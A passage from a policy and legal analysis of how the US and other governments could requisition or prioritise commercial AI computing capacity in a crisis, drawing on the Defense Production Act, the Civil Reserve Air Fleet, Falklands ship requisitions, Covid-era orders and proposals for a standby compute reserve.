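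Section 101 lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent he considers necessary for national defence. The 1950 text covered only materials and facilities, and Congress added services in 1991. That addition matters here because most of what a serving fleet supplies is a service. The Act's definition of services includes any effort needed to develop, produce, deliver or use an industrial resource or a critical technology item, and extends to "other national defense programs and activities". Its definition of facilities covers almost all buildings except farms, churches and private homes, and includes services connected with the use of those buildings. Chips are materials by any ordinary reading. The government could therefore argue that a data centre falls under all three headings, and the company would struggle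 to show that it falls under none of them.

The government has rarely used its allocation power in recent decades. The Defense Department told Nicastro that nobody had invoked it since 1974, but this evidently leaves out the pandemic orders on medical supplies. Rozenshtein quotes Baker, who describes the power's broad language as the kind that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". A court asked to approve a large allocation of computing time would have few earlier decisions to follow.

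Since 1953 the president has had to make two findings before using these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market: that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot be met without disrupting its normal distribution so badly that it causes appreciable hardship. Because the requirement mentions only a "material", the government could argue that computing time is a service and needs no findings. The company could reply that the Act's definition of materials includes services ancillary to their use, such as running a chip for a customer. A careful president would avoid the argument by making the findings, which should not be hard during a chip shortage.

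A separate subsection allows priorities and allocations to maximise domestic energy supplies. It might speed up construction of a power station that a data centre needs, but it was not written to obtain chips.

### Whether an AI project counts as national defence

All these powers depend on the meaning of "national defense". The 1953 definition covered military and atomic energy production, military aid to foreign countries, stockpiling and directly related activity. Congress added emergency preparedness in 1994, the protection of critical infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009. The definition now also covers energy production and space programmes. Critical infrastructure means systems and assets, physical or "cyber-based", so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, including economic security and public health.

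Running models for the army would easily fit this definition, as would using a serving fleet to find weaknesses in the software that runs power grids. A national AI project is less certain to fit. The government could call it a military programme or a directly related activity if its purpose were better weapons or cyber defence, but the connection with defence would be much weaker if its purpose were scientific discovery or economic growth.

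Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues for a narrow reading of the Act. She says it exists to secure tangible goods in a crisis, and that presidents cannot use it for a shortage in a single industry unless the shortage has wider effects on defence. She thinks President Joe Biden overstepped when he used it to speed up the production of baby formula. Her history is useful, though her brief wrongly describes Title II as still in force. The Act's text gives limited support to her reading, since Congress expressly included services and cyber-based systems. Presidents have also stretched the Act for decades. If a shortage of baby formula is close enough to national defence, most military uses of AI will be too, though a court may still decide that the formula order was unlawful.

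### Rated orders under the priorities regulation

The Commerce Department applies Title I through the Defense Priorities and Allocations System regulation, 15 CFR part 700. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the system, last revised the regulation substantially in *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024). Most rated orders are routine. The Defense Department places about 300,000 a year, according to Nicastro, and the Department of Homeland Security reported 120 for 2022.

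The Code of Federal Regulations provides for two ratings, DO and DX. A supplier must fill DO orders before unrated ones, and DX orders before both. DX is for programmes that the defence secretary or his deputy has approved as the most urgent. The Commerce Department can also issue a directive that overrides either rating. A valid order must specify its rating, an approved programme and a delivery date, and include an authorised signature and a statement that it is a rated order. "As soon as possible" does not count as a delivery date, and an order for computing time would presumably need both a start date and an end date.

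A supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing and 10 for a DX order. An emergency preparedness order can shorten this to 12 hours if a hazard is imminent and 6 hours if it has already occurred. Officials could probably use the 6-hour limit after a cyberattack on the power grid, but it would not fit a research race with China.

The basic duty is to accept. Earlier promises to unrated customers are no excuse, and the supplier cannot charge the government more than it charges for comparable unrated orders. If it can't meet the date, it must offer the earliest date it can. It may refuse in a few cases, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise:

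- The buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The order is for an item that the supplier does not supply or a service that it does not perform.
- The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.
- The buyer is a private company that makes the item or performs the service itself.

The exception for a supplier's own use could matter a great deal to AI companies. Suppose a company has 200,000 chips and over the past two years has rented out 20,000 of them, keeping the rest for its own research and products. It would have to accept rated orders for chip time up to 20,000 chips, or up to the share of its capacity that it had rented out, whichever was greater, and could refuse the rest. A company that had never rented out chips could refuse all such orders. Research compute is therefore harder for the government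 to obtain with an ordinary rated order than capacity already for sale. The Commerce Department could override the exception with a directive, but it would have to defend a much more aggressive use of the Act.

A supplier must pass the rating on when it needs goods or services to fill the order. If an AI company receives a DO order from the Pentagon for more inference than its 100,000 chips can supply, it must place a DO order with a cloud provider for the extra capacity. The provider must then displace unrated tenants to make room. An order to one company could therefore take computing time from another company's customers without any official having to decide whose service should suffer. No buyer can use a rated order to get more goods or services than it needs or to get them early, and a supplier needs special permission to use one to buy production equipment or expand its plant.

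The wartime ratings failed because every agency marked its orders A-1, a problem the regulation partly solves. If five agencies each place a DO order for 30,000 of the same 100,000 chips, the operator can accept only three for the same dates. It must reject any order that would interfere with DO orders it has already accepted, and offer a later date. If accepted orders of equal rank conflict, the operator schedules them by delivery date and then by date of receipt, and the Commerce Department can settle any remaining conflicts. The operator therefore knows what to do, but the last two agencies may have to wait until another's contract ends, however urgent their work is.

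### Allocation orders and the communications exclusion

The rules on *Allocation Actions* in the Code of Federal Regulations come much closer to the old requisition power. The Commerce Department can use a set-aside to make a company reserve capacity for rated orders it has not yet received. An allotment caps how much of a material, service or facility may go to a particular use. The department can also issue a directive requiring a company to stop an activity or divert facilities from one purpose to another. It could use a directive to make a cloud company stop running image generators for consumers and give 30,000 chips to a defence agency.

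The department must first write a plan that covers the facilities concerned, the quantities and dates, and the effect on the civilian market. It can allocate only if priorities would not meet the need, or would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the normal economy. It must also spread the burden fairly and not make any one company give up a disproportionate share of its civilian market. An order that took all of one AI company's capacity and none of its rivals' would seem to break that rule. The department also may not ration services at the retail level, so it could cut the capacity behind a chatbot but probably could not decide which households may use it.

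Other departments control food, energy, health resources, civil transport and water. The Energy Department would have authority over the electricity for a requisitioned data centre, and the Army Corps of Engineers over its cooling water.

The regulation also excludes communications services subject to Executive Order 13618, a 2012 order about keeping the government's communications working in emergencies. This probably does not exempt AI inference, because the order concerns the links that officials need to reach each other and the public, while inference servers mostly process information for the person who sent it. A cloud company's network connections or messaging products might be exempt, but no court seems to have ruled on which services qualify. Even if inference were exempt, the exclusion limits only the Commerce Department's regulation. The president's power under section 101 covers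 services in general, and he could delegate it to another department.

### Broken contracts and penalties

A company that reassigns 30,000 chips to a rated order will break commitments to other customers. Section 707 of the Act protects it from damages and penalties for anything that results directly or indirectly from obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The displaced customers bear the loss, much as Omnia did in the First World War. The Congressional Research Service lists this section, 50 U.S.C. 4557, among the few that do not expire.

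An order that lacks any required element is unrated, and the Department of Commerce (2025) warns in a guide that a supplier who gives it priority anyway is not protected. Courts have sometimes been more lenient. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines after officials had informally pressed it to put military work first. A jury awarded Eastern more than $20 million, but in 1976 an appeals court overturned the verdict and held that informal pressure could also excuse a delay. It would still be prudent for an AI company to ask for a complete rated order.

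Section 707 also does not oblige the government to cover a company's legal bills. Companies that made the herbicide Agent Orange under compulsory orders settled a lawsuit brought by veterans and then sought reimbursement from the government, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1996. A cloud company could face the same problem if a foreign customer sued it in a foreign court that did not recognise the American defence. According to the Commerce Department's guide, the priorities regulation has no authority outside the United States, so it would not cover chips in Norway or the Gulf.

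Wilfully disobeying Title I is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A company renting out 30,000 chips at $4 an hour each would earn that much in five minutes. General sentencing law allows larger fines for companies, but fines alone would not deter a large one. The threat of prison for an executive is a stronger deterrent, and the government can also ask a court for an injunction. A company could obey, accept payment and challenge the order in court at the same time, so it would have little reason to refuse outright.

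### Takeover powers outside the Act

Section 18 of the Selective Service Act, which Truman did not use, is still law at 50 U.S.C. 3816. It lets the president place a compulsory order for articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or for atomic energy work. If the company does not fill the order, the president can take immediate possession of its plant, mine or other facility and run it, but must pay fair compensation. The maximum penalty is a $50,000 fine and three years in prison, which is higher than under the Defense Production Act. When Congress let that act lapse in 1990, Section 18 served as a substitute. In January 1991, days before the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush delegated the section's priority power to the Commerce Department.

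A data centre could be an "other facility", but it must be capable of producing the articles or materials ordered, and inference is a service. Congress added services to Title I in 1991 but not to section 18. The government's best option might be to order a trained model, call it an article, and seize the data centre if the company refused to train it. A wartime court might interpret "articles or materials" as broadly as the appeals court interpreted the statute in the Montgomery Ward case, but the government still could not use section 18 for a general research project, because the product must be exclusively for military or atomic use. An older provision, descended from the National Defense Act of 1916, lets the president take over plants that can make arms or necessary supplies for the armed forces when war is under way or imminent. It also concerns manufacturing, so it presents much the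 same difficulty.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, 47 U.S.C. 606, gives the president more direct control over a smaller class of property. In any proclaimed national emergency, the president can close radio stations or let a government department use them. Congress extended the section to wire communications in January 1942, after the attack on Pearl Harbor. If the president proclaims a state or threat of war, he can authorise a department to use or control any "facility or station for wire communication", with its equipment, for just compensation.

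Section 706 of the Communications Act is the broadest surviving power to take over a working network, and a government might try to stretch it to cover AI. The Act defines wire communication as the transmission of writing, signals, pictures and sounds by cable, including the equipment and services "incidental to such transmission". Prompts and answers travel by cable, and a data centre's many switches and routers plainly qualify. But the AI chips compute the answer before the network carries it, and it would be odd to call the most expensive machines in the building incidental to its cables. A court might accept the government's reading in the first week of a war, but the better view is that section 706 covers the network and not the chips.

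The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the least suited to taking a fleet of chips, although presidents use it far more often than section 18 or section 706. Once the president declares an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad, he can block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. He can confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreign persons, organisations or countries that he finds took part. This power does not reach chips owned by an American cloud company. The president could, however, prohibit the company from serving any foreign tenants it has, and a rated order could then claim the chips they had been using without displacing American customers.

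## Standby fleets, Covid orders and requisition laws abroad, 1953 to 2024

The American government seems to have managed well enough without the requisition power it lost in 1953. The armed forces wanted far more aircraft and ships for a war than they could afford to own in peacetime, so they paid companies in advance for a promise to supply the rest. Britain kept an older power to take merchant ships and used it in 1982.

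### The Civil Reserve Air Fleet

The Civil Reserve Air Fleet consists of airliners and freighters that American airlines have promised to the military for emergencies. The Defense and Commerce Departments set it up in December 1951, after the Berlin Airlift. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Afghanistan Evacuation* (2021), the fleet operates under the allocation power in Title I of the Act, but airlines join by contract. To enter the international part of the fleet, an airline must commit 40% of its suitable aircraft and maintain four complete crews for each one. The military therefore gets pilots and mechanics along with the aircraft.

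In return, the Defense Department offers its peacetime passenger and cargo contracts to airlines that have pledged aircraft, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*. Around the time of the 1990 activation, the Air Force paid 32 airlines about $700 million a year, according to StrategyPage's *Air Transportation* (2003). The aircraft fly ordinary commercial routes until the military calls them up. In August 2021 the fleet had 450 aircraft from 24 airlines, and The War Zone's *What The Civil Reserve Air Fleet Is* lists 413 of them in the international segment.

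The military can call up the fleet in three stages. Stage I is for a minor regional crisis or disaster relief, stage II for a major war in one region and stage III for national mobilisation. The commander of US Transportation Command gives the order with the defence secretary's approval. Airlines then have 24, 48 or 72 hours to get their aircraft ready, depending on the stage, according to We Are The Mighty's *Everything you need to know about the Civil Reserve Air Fleet*. They continue to fly and maintain the aircraft. According to an official description quoted in Aviation Today (2021), the airlines keep their civil status while the military controls the missions.

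The first activation began on 17 August 1990, about two weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Stage I gave the Air Force roughly 40 aircraft, and the Air Force added stage II in January 1991 as the air war started. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *August 17, 1990*, the airlines flew 5,460 missions and carried 726,000 passengers and 230,000 tons of cargo, for $1.4 billion. That is about $256,000 a mission. The activation lasted until 24 May 1991.

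In February 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, the Pentagon called on 22 airlines for 78 aircraft, 47 of them passenger aircraft and 31 wide-body freighters. The military seems to have needed only the passenger aircraft, because freight airlines had already volunteered enough capacity. StrategyPage pointed out that airlines volunteered readily because their business was depressed at the time.

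The 2021 activation was much smaller. Janes' *US begins Civil Reserve Air Fleet missions* reports that the Pentagon called up 18 aircraft from six airlines on 22 August to help with the evacuation from Afghanistan, and that the first missions began the next day. The aircraft carried evacuees onward from bases elsewhere and did not fly into Kabul, so that military aircraft could concentrate on the dangerous part of the journey. The Pentagon expected no major effect on commercial flights, which is plausible because it was taking only 4% of the fleet.

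There have been only three activations in seventy years, mainly because airlines usually volunteer. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, activation happens when too few of them do. The Defense Department says nobody has used the allocation power since 1974, which is consistent with the three activations only if a call-up counts as performing a contract rather than exercising the power. Airlines have little to sue over when they have already agreed to the terms.

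The fleet's weak point is the peacetime reward for airlines. *Military Readiness* (2002), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, found that the fleet could respond as planned but that the incentives might need revamping. It explains that the Air Force could have flown some missions more cheaply with smaller wide-body aircraft, which would also have given more of the participating airlines a share of the business. More recently, the fleet's programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a couple of companies were struggling with the cost and availability of new aircraft, though he did not expect any to leave.

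### Merchant ships, by agreement and by requisition

Sealift works in much the same way. Under the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement, which dates from 1997, American shipping lines promise ship space, containers and inland transport in three stages. By stage III a line must commit at least half its capacity. In peacetime it gets preference for military cargo. A separate programme also pays the owners of about 60 ships roughly $5 million a ship each year, and these ships must be fully available in an emergency.

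The sealift agreement relies on Title VII of the Act, which lets competitors plan together for an emergency without breaking antitrust law. AI companies would need the same protection to agree on how many chips each would give up. The government does not appear to have activated the agreement in any war since 1997, because shipping lines carried the cargo for Iraq and Afghanistan under ordinary contracts.

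The government also owns a reserve of old cargo ships. When it called up the first group in August 1990, only about a quarter were ready on schedule. Many had steam engines that few working sailors still knew how to run. Ships and data centres in daily commercial use already have staff who know how to run them.

Britain had no comparable agreement when Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982. Two days later the Queen approved the Requisitioning of Ships Order 1982, which let ministers take any British ship and anything on board. The order rested on the royal prerogative, the powers that the Crown still holds without an Act of Parliament. Truman had claimed a similar power for the American presidency in 1952, but the Supreme Court rejected the claim.

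Counts of the merchant ships that took part range from about 45 to more than 60, depending on whether they include ships that arrived after the fighting. Many of the ships, especially the tankers, sailed under ordinary charters. The government used requisition mainly for ships already committed to other customers, such as cruise liners with passengers booked. Requisition gave the owners a legal defence against claims from those customers.

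Shipyards converted the ships in days. The liner Canberra reached Southampton on 7 April, where workers fitted helicopter decks, and sailed for the South Atlantic with troops aboard on 9 April. A yard in Gibraltar turned the Uganda, a cruise ship for schoolchildren, into a hospital ship in about 65 hours. The Queen Elizabeth 2 and the container ship Atlantic Conveyor each took a little over a week. The navy adapted the Atlantic Conveyor to carry helicopters and jump jets, and Argentine missiles destroyed it on 25 May. The government paid the owners for the hire of their ships, covered the cost of converting and restoring them, and compensated Cunard for the Atlantic Conveyor. Most of the crews went willingly, for extra pay.

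Ships were requisitioned quickly in 1982 probably as much because ministers knew exactly what they wanted from each one as because they had the legal power. AI servers would not need physical conversion, such as the addition of a helicopter deck, but someone would still have to decide which models to run on them and for whom. After a loss like that of the Atlantic Conveyor, a cloud company would also want the government to insure its data centres, as the American government does for reserve aircraft when private insurers withdraw.

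### Ventilators, masks and vaccine supplies, 2020 to 2021

Cecire (2025), in *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act in the Era of Defense Mobilization*, describes the pandemic as the first time since the Korean War that the government applied the Act so widely in something close to national mobilisation. The pandemic is therefore the best recent evidence of what compulsory orders add to ordinary buying, but their effect is hard to isolate because officials often announced an order after a company had already started work.

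General Motors is the best-known case. On 27 March 2020 President Donald Trump directed his health secretary to use the Act to make the company accept ventilator contracts and give them priority. General Motors had already been working for about a week with Ventec, a small ventilator maker, and had picked a factory in Kokomo, Indiana. On 8 April the government signed a rated contract for 30,000 ventilators by the end of August, with 6,132 due by 1 June. The price was $489 million, or about $16,300 per ventilator. The first machines left the factory in mid-April, and the company finished the order around the beginning of September.

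The presidential order can't have contributed much to ventilators that appeared only three weeks later. The government's money mattered more, since no car company would have built 30,000 ventilators without a buyer. The priority rating presumably helped too, because Ventec's design needed hundreds of parts from suppliers that other ventilator makers were also trying to buy from. But by the summer the government had ordered more ventilators than it needed, and it cancelled most of a 43,000-ventilator contract with Philips after the company had delivered 12,300.

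On 2 April Trump ordered officials to acquire as many of 3M's N95 respirators as they thought appropriate. 3M was already making about 35 million a month in the United States, and no order could quickly raise that number. The White House also wanted the company to import masks from its factories abroad and stop exporting American-made ones to Canada and Latin America. 3M publicly objected to stopping the exports. On 6 April the two sides agreed that 3M would import 166.5 million respirators over three months, mostly from China, and keep supplying its Canadian and Latin American customers.

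The imports helped, but they depended on 3M's cooperation and China's permission, because the Act gave the government no power over a factory in China. The order probably made 3M more willing to bargain. The government might likewise get more capacity from American companies' data centres abroad by negotiating than by issuing orders.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used the allocation power in a rule that took effect on 7 April 2020. Customs officers held export shipments of respirators, surgical masks and gloves while FEMA decided whether to buy them, return them for sale at home or let them leave. The rule exempted manufacturers that had long-standing export contracts and sold at least 80% of their American output in the United States. FEMA extended it until June 2021. A government could get a similar result with AI inference by capping the share of a serving fleet that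 foreign customers may use, although it could not hold a model's answers at the border.

In vaccine production the government mostly used priority ratings on contracts it had already paid for. Vaccine makers passed their ratings on to suppliers of filters, plastic bags and glass vials. Cecire cites an official involved in the vaccine programme who credits these powers with rapid coordination between agencies and companies. It is less clear how much they helped Pfizer. In February 2021 the government gave the company priority for filtration equipment and filling pumps. But Pfizer had already said in January that it would deliver 200 million doses by the end of May, two months early, partly because regulators now counted six doses in each vial instead of five.

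Covid vaccine orders placed under the US Defense Production Act displaced other customers. In December 2020 they took production slots at Catalent, which made a drug for Horizon that treats a thyroid disease that damages the eyes. Patients went without the drug until the spring. In India, the head of the Serum Institute complained that American priorities were holding up materials for his vaccines. In June 2021 the White House removed the priority ratings from three vaccines that the United States was not yet using, to free supplies. Officials had not intended to deprive thyroid patients of a drug, and a hospital that relies on an AI service could also lose it without anyone intending that.

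Some orders could not succeed because there were too few workers. In April 2020, Trump used the Defense Production Act to direct meat-processing plants to stay open, which Mehra thinks went beyond the statute. Plants still slowed down or closed when workers fell ill.

Coordination was poor. FEMA is formally the lead agency for the Act, but its role is largely incidental in practice, according to Cecire, and the White House ended up doing the work. State and local officials were often confused about who was buying what, and some accused the federal government of interfering with their supplies. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2021 that a committee Congress had authorised in 2009 to coordinate use of the Act did not appear to be doing so. If the government wanted to ration computing time next month, it would probably have to create an office to do it.

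### Requisition laws in Britain, France, the EU and China

Other governments have newer statutes than the American one, and some are broader. None of these governments appears to have used its statute to take over a data centre.

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens serious damage to security. The emergency must be happening or about to happen, so a research race with another country would not qualify unless it came with a threat of war. The Crown makes the regulations by Order in Council, or a senior minister does if there is no time. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and in any case after thirty, although ministers can then make new ones. The regulations can provide for the requisition or confiscation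 of property "with or without compensation", but they must respect the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects property, so a government that paid nothing for 30,000 chips would probably lose in court. Chips and buildings are property. Whether computing services are is less certain, but the regulations can also protect or restore a communication system, and ministers could require a company to carry out functions under them. No British government had used these powers by 2024. During the pandemic, ministers relied on public health law and a new statute instead.

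France rewrote its requisition rules in August 2023, in its military spending law for 2024 to 2030. The Council of Ministers can now authorise requisition by decree when there is a present or foreseeable threat to activities essential to the life of the nation, the protection of the population, the country's territory or its institutions, or when France has to meet its defence commitments to allies. The prime minister can act alone in an urgent defence matter. The decree can cover any person or company and any goods or services needed to meet the threat. Of the laws discussed here, this one most clearly covers a serving fleet, because the government could demand the chips, the inference or the engineers without arguing about which category applied. A "foreseeable" threat is also much easier to show than an emergency already under way. The state pays for direct and certain material losses,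 a formula that seems to leave little room for lost profits. The same law lets the government order defence suppliers to hold stocks and to fill military orders first.

The European Union leaves requisition to national governments. It has two laws for prioritising supplies in a crisis, but neither covers computing services. Under the European Chips Act of 2023, the member states' governments, acting in the Council on a proposal from the European Commission, can declare a crisis in chip supply. The Commission can then, as a last resort, order certain chip factories to prioritise particular products for critical sectors such as health, energy and defence. These are mainly factories that received a special status or public money on the condition that they accept such orders. The customer pays a fair and reasonable price. The orders do not apply to companies that only own or rent finished chips.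 The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act of 2024, which has applied since May 2026, lets the Commission ask companies to prioritise crisis goods after the Council has declared an emergency. A company can decline if it gives its reasons, but once it accepts, the request overrides its other contracts. These requests cover goods, not cloud services, and the law excludes semiconductors, which the Chips Act already covers.

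China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 allows requisition once the state has decided to mobilise and its own reserves cannot meet the need. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress makes that decision when the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security is under threat, and the State Council and the Central Military Commission jointly direct the mobilisation. The law covers facilities, equipment, premises and other materials that organisations and individuals use for production, services or daily life, which would include a data centre, and probably one that a foreign company owns in China. A separate provision lets the state control whole industries, including telecommunications and information networks, and could cover the inference service itself. Local governments must return the property after use, restore anything they have altered, and compensate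 for losses and direct economic damage under state rules. Beijing may never need these powers for AI, since the Cairo Review lists compute allocation and administrative guidance among the tools it already uses to steer companies. The Review also argues that an outright takeover could drive away the engineers the best laboratories depend on.

### A standby agreement for computing power

The only emergency call-up of computing so far was voluntary. In March 2020 the American government, universities and companies formed the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium to give researchers free use of supercomputers and cloud systems. According to *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a White House report by the National Science and Technology Council, the consortium had a working procedure for sharing out machines within a week, largely because it borrowed the National Science Foundation's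 system for reviewing proposals. The consortium grew to 43 members, reviewed more than 180 proposals and supported over 100 projects on the virus and possible treatments.

The consortium had no formal agreements with its members, so it was limited to open research that anyone could publish. That ruled out most work on patient care, let alone defence. Diverting machines to it also delayed other science, and the people running it still had their ordinary jobs to do.

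The White House report proposed a permanent reserve, explicitly modelled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet and the merchant marine. Providers would sign agreements in advance, a small office would set the conditions for calling on them, and everyone would practise at least once a year. The office and its software would cost about $4 million a year, and the machines would cost far more. Agencies' experience suggested that a provider needs about 20% more capacity than it normally uses. The government could pay for the extra machines, let the provider use them in ordinary times, and in exchange claim a much larger share of the whole system in a crisis. For the imagined fleet of 100,000 chips, the extra 20,000 would cost about $1.6 billion.

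A government request for ideas had drawn only seven responses. In one, Hewlett Packard Enterprise argued that providers should not be able to opt out once their machines matched a need, which would have turned a voluntary scheme into something like the airlines' contracts. The reserve has moved slowly since. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) describes a one-day exercise on 21 August 2024 in which federal officials worked through two imaginary crises. IDA's summary of the exercise, *A National Strategic Computing Reserve to Aid Disaster Response* (2025), covers how to share out federal computing resources, with little on the large commercial fleets.

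Two proposals from 2026 are aimed squarely at those fleets. Major Katherine Carroll, a US Space Force officer and a fellow at CSET, worries that the military will run out of chips cleared for classified work. In *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (2026), an opinion article reproduced by QOSHE, she argues for contracts like the airlines' that would let the military use commercial data centres in an emergency. The Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a Washington research group, calls for a "Strategic Compute Reserve" of commercial data centres that the government would secure and certify in peacetime. It cites the first 38 days of the American operation against Iran, when the military's daily use of AI through its Maven targeting system rose by 4,425% and peaked at 20 billion tokens a day. (Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.)

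Twenty billion tokens a day is about 230,000 a second. If each chip handled only 100 tokens a second, which is slow for a modern chip serving many users at once, roughly 2,300 chips would be enough. A war ten times as demanding would need 23,000, still less than a quarter of the imagined fleet. Retraining models during a war, which is central to Carroll's case, could take many more. But for inference, the shortage is evidently of chips in approved buildings, and a standby agreement would have to address that first.

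Moving classified work to commercial data centres is hard, because it must run in dedicated, government-controlled facilities staffed by American citizens. Commercial data centres may employ foreign nationals and have weaker physical security. Carroll would rely on software controls that restrict who can see the data and remove all traces afterwards. She concedes that these controls are not foolproof, but thinks the risk may be worth taking in a fast-moving crisis. The Special Competitive Studies Project would do the security work in advance, which seems safer but would certainly cost more. In 2021 the reserve aircraft avoided a similar difficulty by staying away from Kabul and taking over easier flights from military aircraft. There is less scope for this in computing, because the military's classified chips presumably do little unclassified work that commercial data centres could take over.

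The government could also buy its own chips. The Pentagon has asked Congress for $29.5 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in fiscal 2027, according to DefenseScoop. In a letter to congressional leaders, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for a dedicated supply of computing power under government control and compared it to the national oil reserve. OpenAI would like to sell the models that run there, and a government with plenty of chips has less reason to take OpenAI's. The comparison is also weak because chips, unlike oil, go out of date, though Lehane acknowledges differences and asks for computing power that the government can refresh. Carroll opposes stockpiling, arguing that the chips would sit idle between crises and push up prices for everyone else. The Army may offer a middle course. In March 2026 it conditionally chose two companies to build commercial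 data centres on its bases. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) presents this as a way to work with industry on Army land, but a commercial data centre on a base would also be much easier to convert to government use.

If a company with 100,000 chips signed up on the airlines' terms, it would pledge 40,000 of them, together with the staff to run them. A call-up in proportion to that of 2021 would take 1,600. The company could release these almost at once, because cloud providers already sell some capacity cheaply on condition that they can take it back at short notice. Amazon gives such customers two minutes' warning. A standby agreement could take capacity from those customers first and from hospitals and banks only at stage III. It could also settle which uses the company will refuse to serve, so that the company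 and the government don't have to argue about this in the first week of a war.

Price is the main obstacle. The airlines joined because military business was worth having, especially in bad years, whereas AI companies can currently sell nearly all their computing power. At $4 an hour per chip, renting 30,000 chips for a year costs about $1.05 billion, more than the Air Force was paying all 32 airlines a year around 1990. An option on the chips should cost much less than renting them, though the difference depends on how often the company expects the government to exercise it. If demand for AI fell, companies with underused data centres would probably be eager to join.

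Such an agreement would suit a national AI research project badly. The reserve air fleet's longest call-up lasted nine months and the most recent only a few weeks, and each time the airlines knew they would get their aircraft back after the crisis. For a research project, the government would want as many chips as possible for as long as it thought a rival might be ahead. No company would agree to that in peacetime in return for a share of the Pentagon's ordinary business, so a government that wanted to use a serving fleet for research would have to buy the capacity at close to the market price or compel the owner to give it up.

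## First plans to use state power over AI computing, 2021 to 2024

In April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released, the former military appeals judge James Baker published a paper on how the Defense Production Act might apply to AI. Over the next few years, President Biden used the Act to require information from AI companies, and a policy researcher proposed using it to buy chips. By the end of 2024, a commission that advises Congress had called for a national AI project. Little of this work concerned chips that were already serving customers.

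### Baker's reading of the Act

In his paper for CSET, Baker wrote that AI development depends on hardware, data, talent, algorithms and computing capacity. He thought the Act could help the government with nearly all of them.

| What AI needs | Part of the Act | Use that Baker suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Title I | Give defence priority in the production of general-purpose chips |
| Chipmaking machines | Title III | Pay for an American source of extreme ultraviolet scanners, which only one Dutch company makes |
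| Cloud computing | Title I | Put government jobs first, in general or only in a crisis |
| Electricity | Title I, energy subsection | Direct power to server farms |
| Labelled data | Title III | Guarantee purchases for military and intelligence agencies |
| Experts | Title VII | Waive hiring rules; train a reserve of outside executives |

The Act helps least with recruiting experts. Even with the usual hiring rules waived, federal salaries were capped at $207,000 in 2019, while a new computer science PhD could earn as much as $600,000 at a leading technology company. A government that requisitioned chips for a research project would need another way to recruit the researchers.

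Baker thought the government might do better to save the Act's allocation power for an emergency, such as a war or an AI "breakout" that gave another country a decisive security advantage. This was policy advice, since Section 101 doesn't require an emergency. His reasons were mostly practical. The government had used allocation so rarely that neither officials nor companies knew how far the power went. Companies might argue in court that an order had nothing to do with national defence, that it violated their rights to free speech or property, or even that the power had lapsed through disuse. Baker also suspected that presidents would hesitate to use such broad language for fear of where it might lead. He wanted Congress and the Justice Department to settle the power's limits before a crisis.

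Baker's second kind of emergency would be much harder to recognise than a war. If a Chinese laboratory announced a startling new model, American intelligence agencies might argue for months about whether it gave China a decisive advantage. Officials would then be asking cloud companies to drop customers based on evidence the companies could not see.

His doubts about making a company produce something new came partly from the word "under" in section 101, which gives priority to performance "under contracts or orders". This could mean only existing contracts, although the section also mentions requiring companies to accept contracts. The pandemic did not settle the question, because the car companies that built ventilators had partners already in that business, and Merck helped make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine under licence.

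Baker also thought that section 707 protects a company that breaks a contract to obey an order, but not one whose product injures somebody. That difference would matter a great deal to an AI company if the army ordered it to adapt a chatbot for choosing targets. Few companies would want to test his reading in court, though other lawyers could dispute it because section 707 covers "damages or penalties for any act" without excluding injury claims.

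### The reporting order of October 2023

Baker thought that section 705, in Title VII, could prove as important for AI as Title I. The section lets the president demand information needed to administer the Act, by subpoena if necessary. The Commerce Department normally uses it to survey industries for weak points in supply. As of 2021, the department's last published survey of American AI was from 1994. Baker's CSET paper suggested using the section to follow AI research and forecast breakthroughs. He expected a fight over this, since many AI companies had never thought of themselves as part of the defence industry. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush had complained that in peacetime the provision would intrude on the owners and employees of American businesses.

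President Biden relied on the Act for this purpose in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. Companies had to tell the government if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences. They had to describe how they protected the model, say who held its parameters and hand over safety test results. Anyone who owned or was acquiring a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. A cluster met the threshold if its machines were in a single data centre, were joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits a second and could together perform 10²⁰ operations a second for training AI.

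An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision companies commonly use for training, so the hardware threshold is about 100,000 H100s. The imagined fleet of 100,000 Blackwell chips, equal to 250,000 H100s, would easily exceed the threshold at one site but fall below it at every site if spread evenly over five. A serving fleet is easier to divide than a training cluster, because companies can run copies of a model in different buildings to serve customers. These reports would therefore have given officials an incomplete list of chips to requisition.

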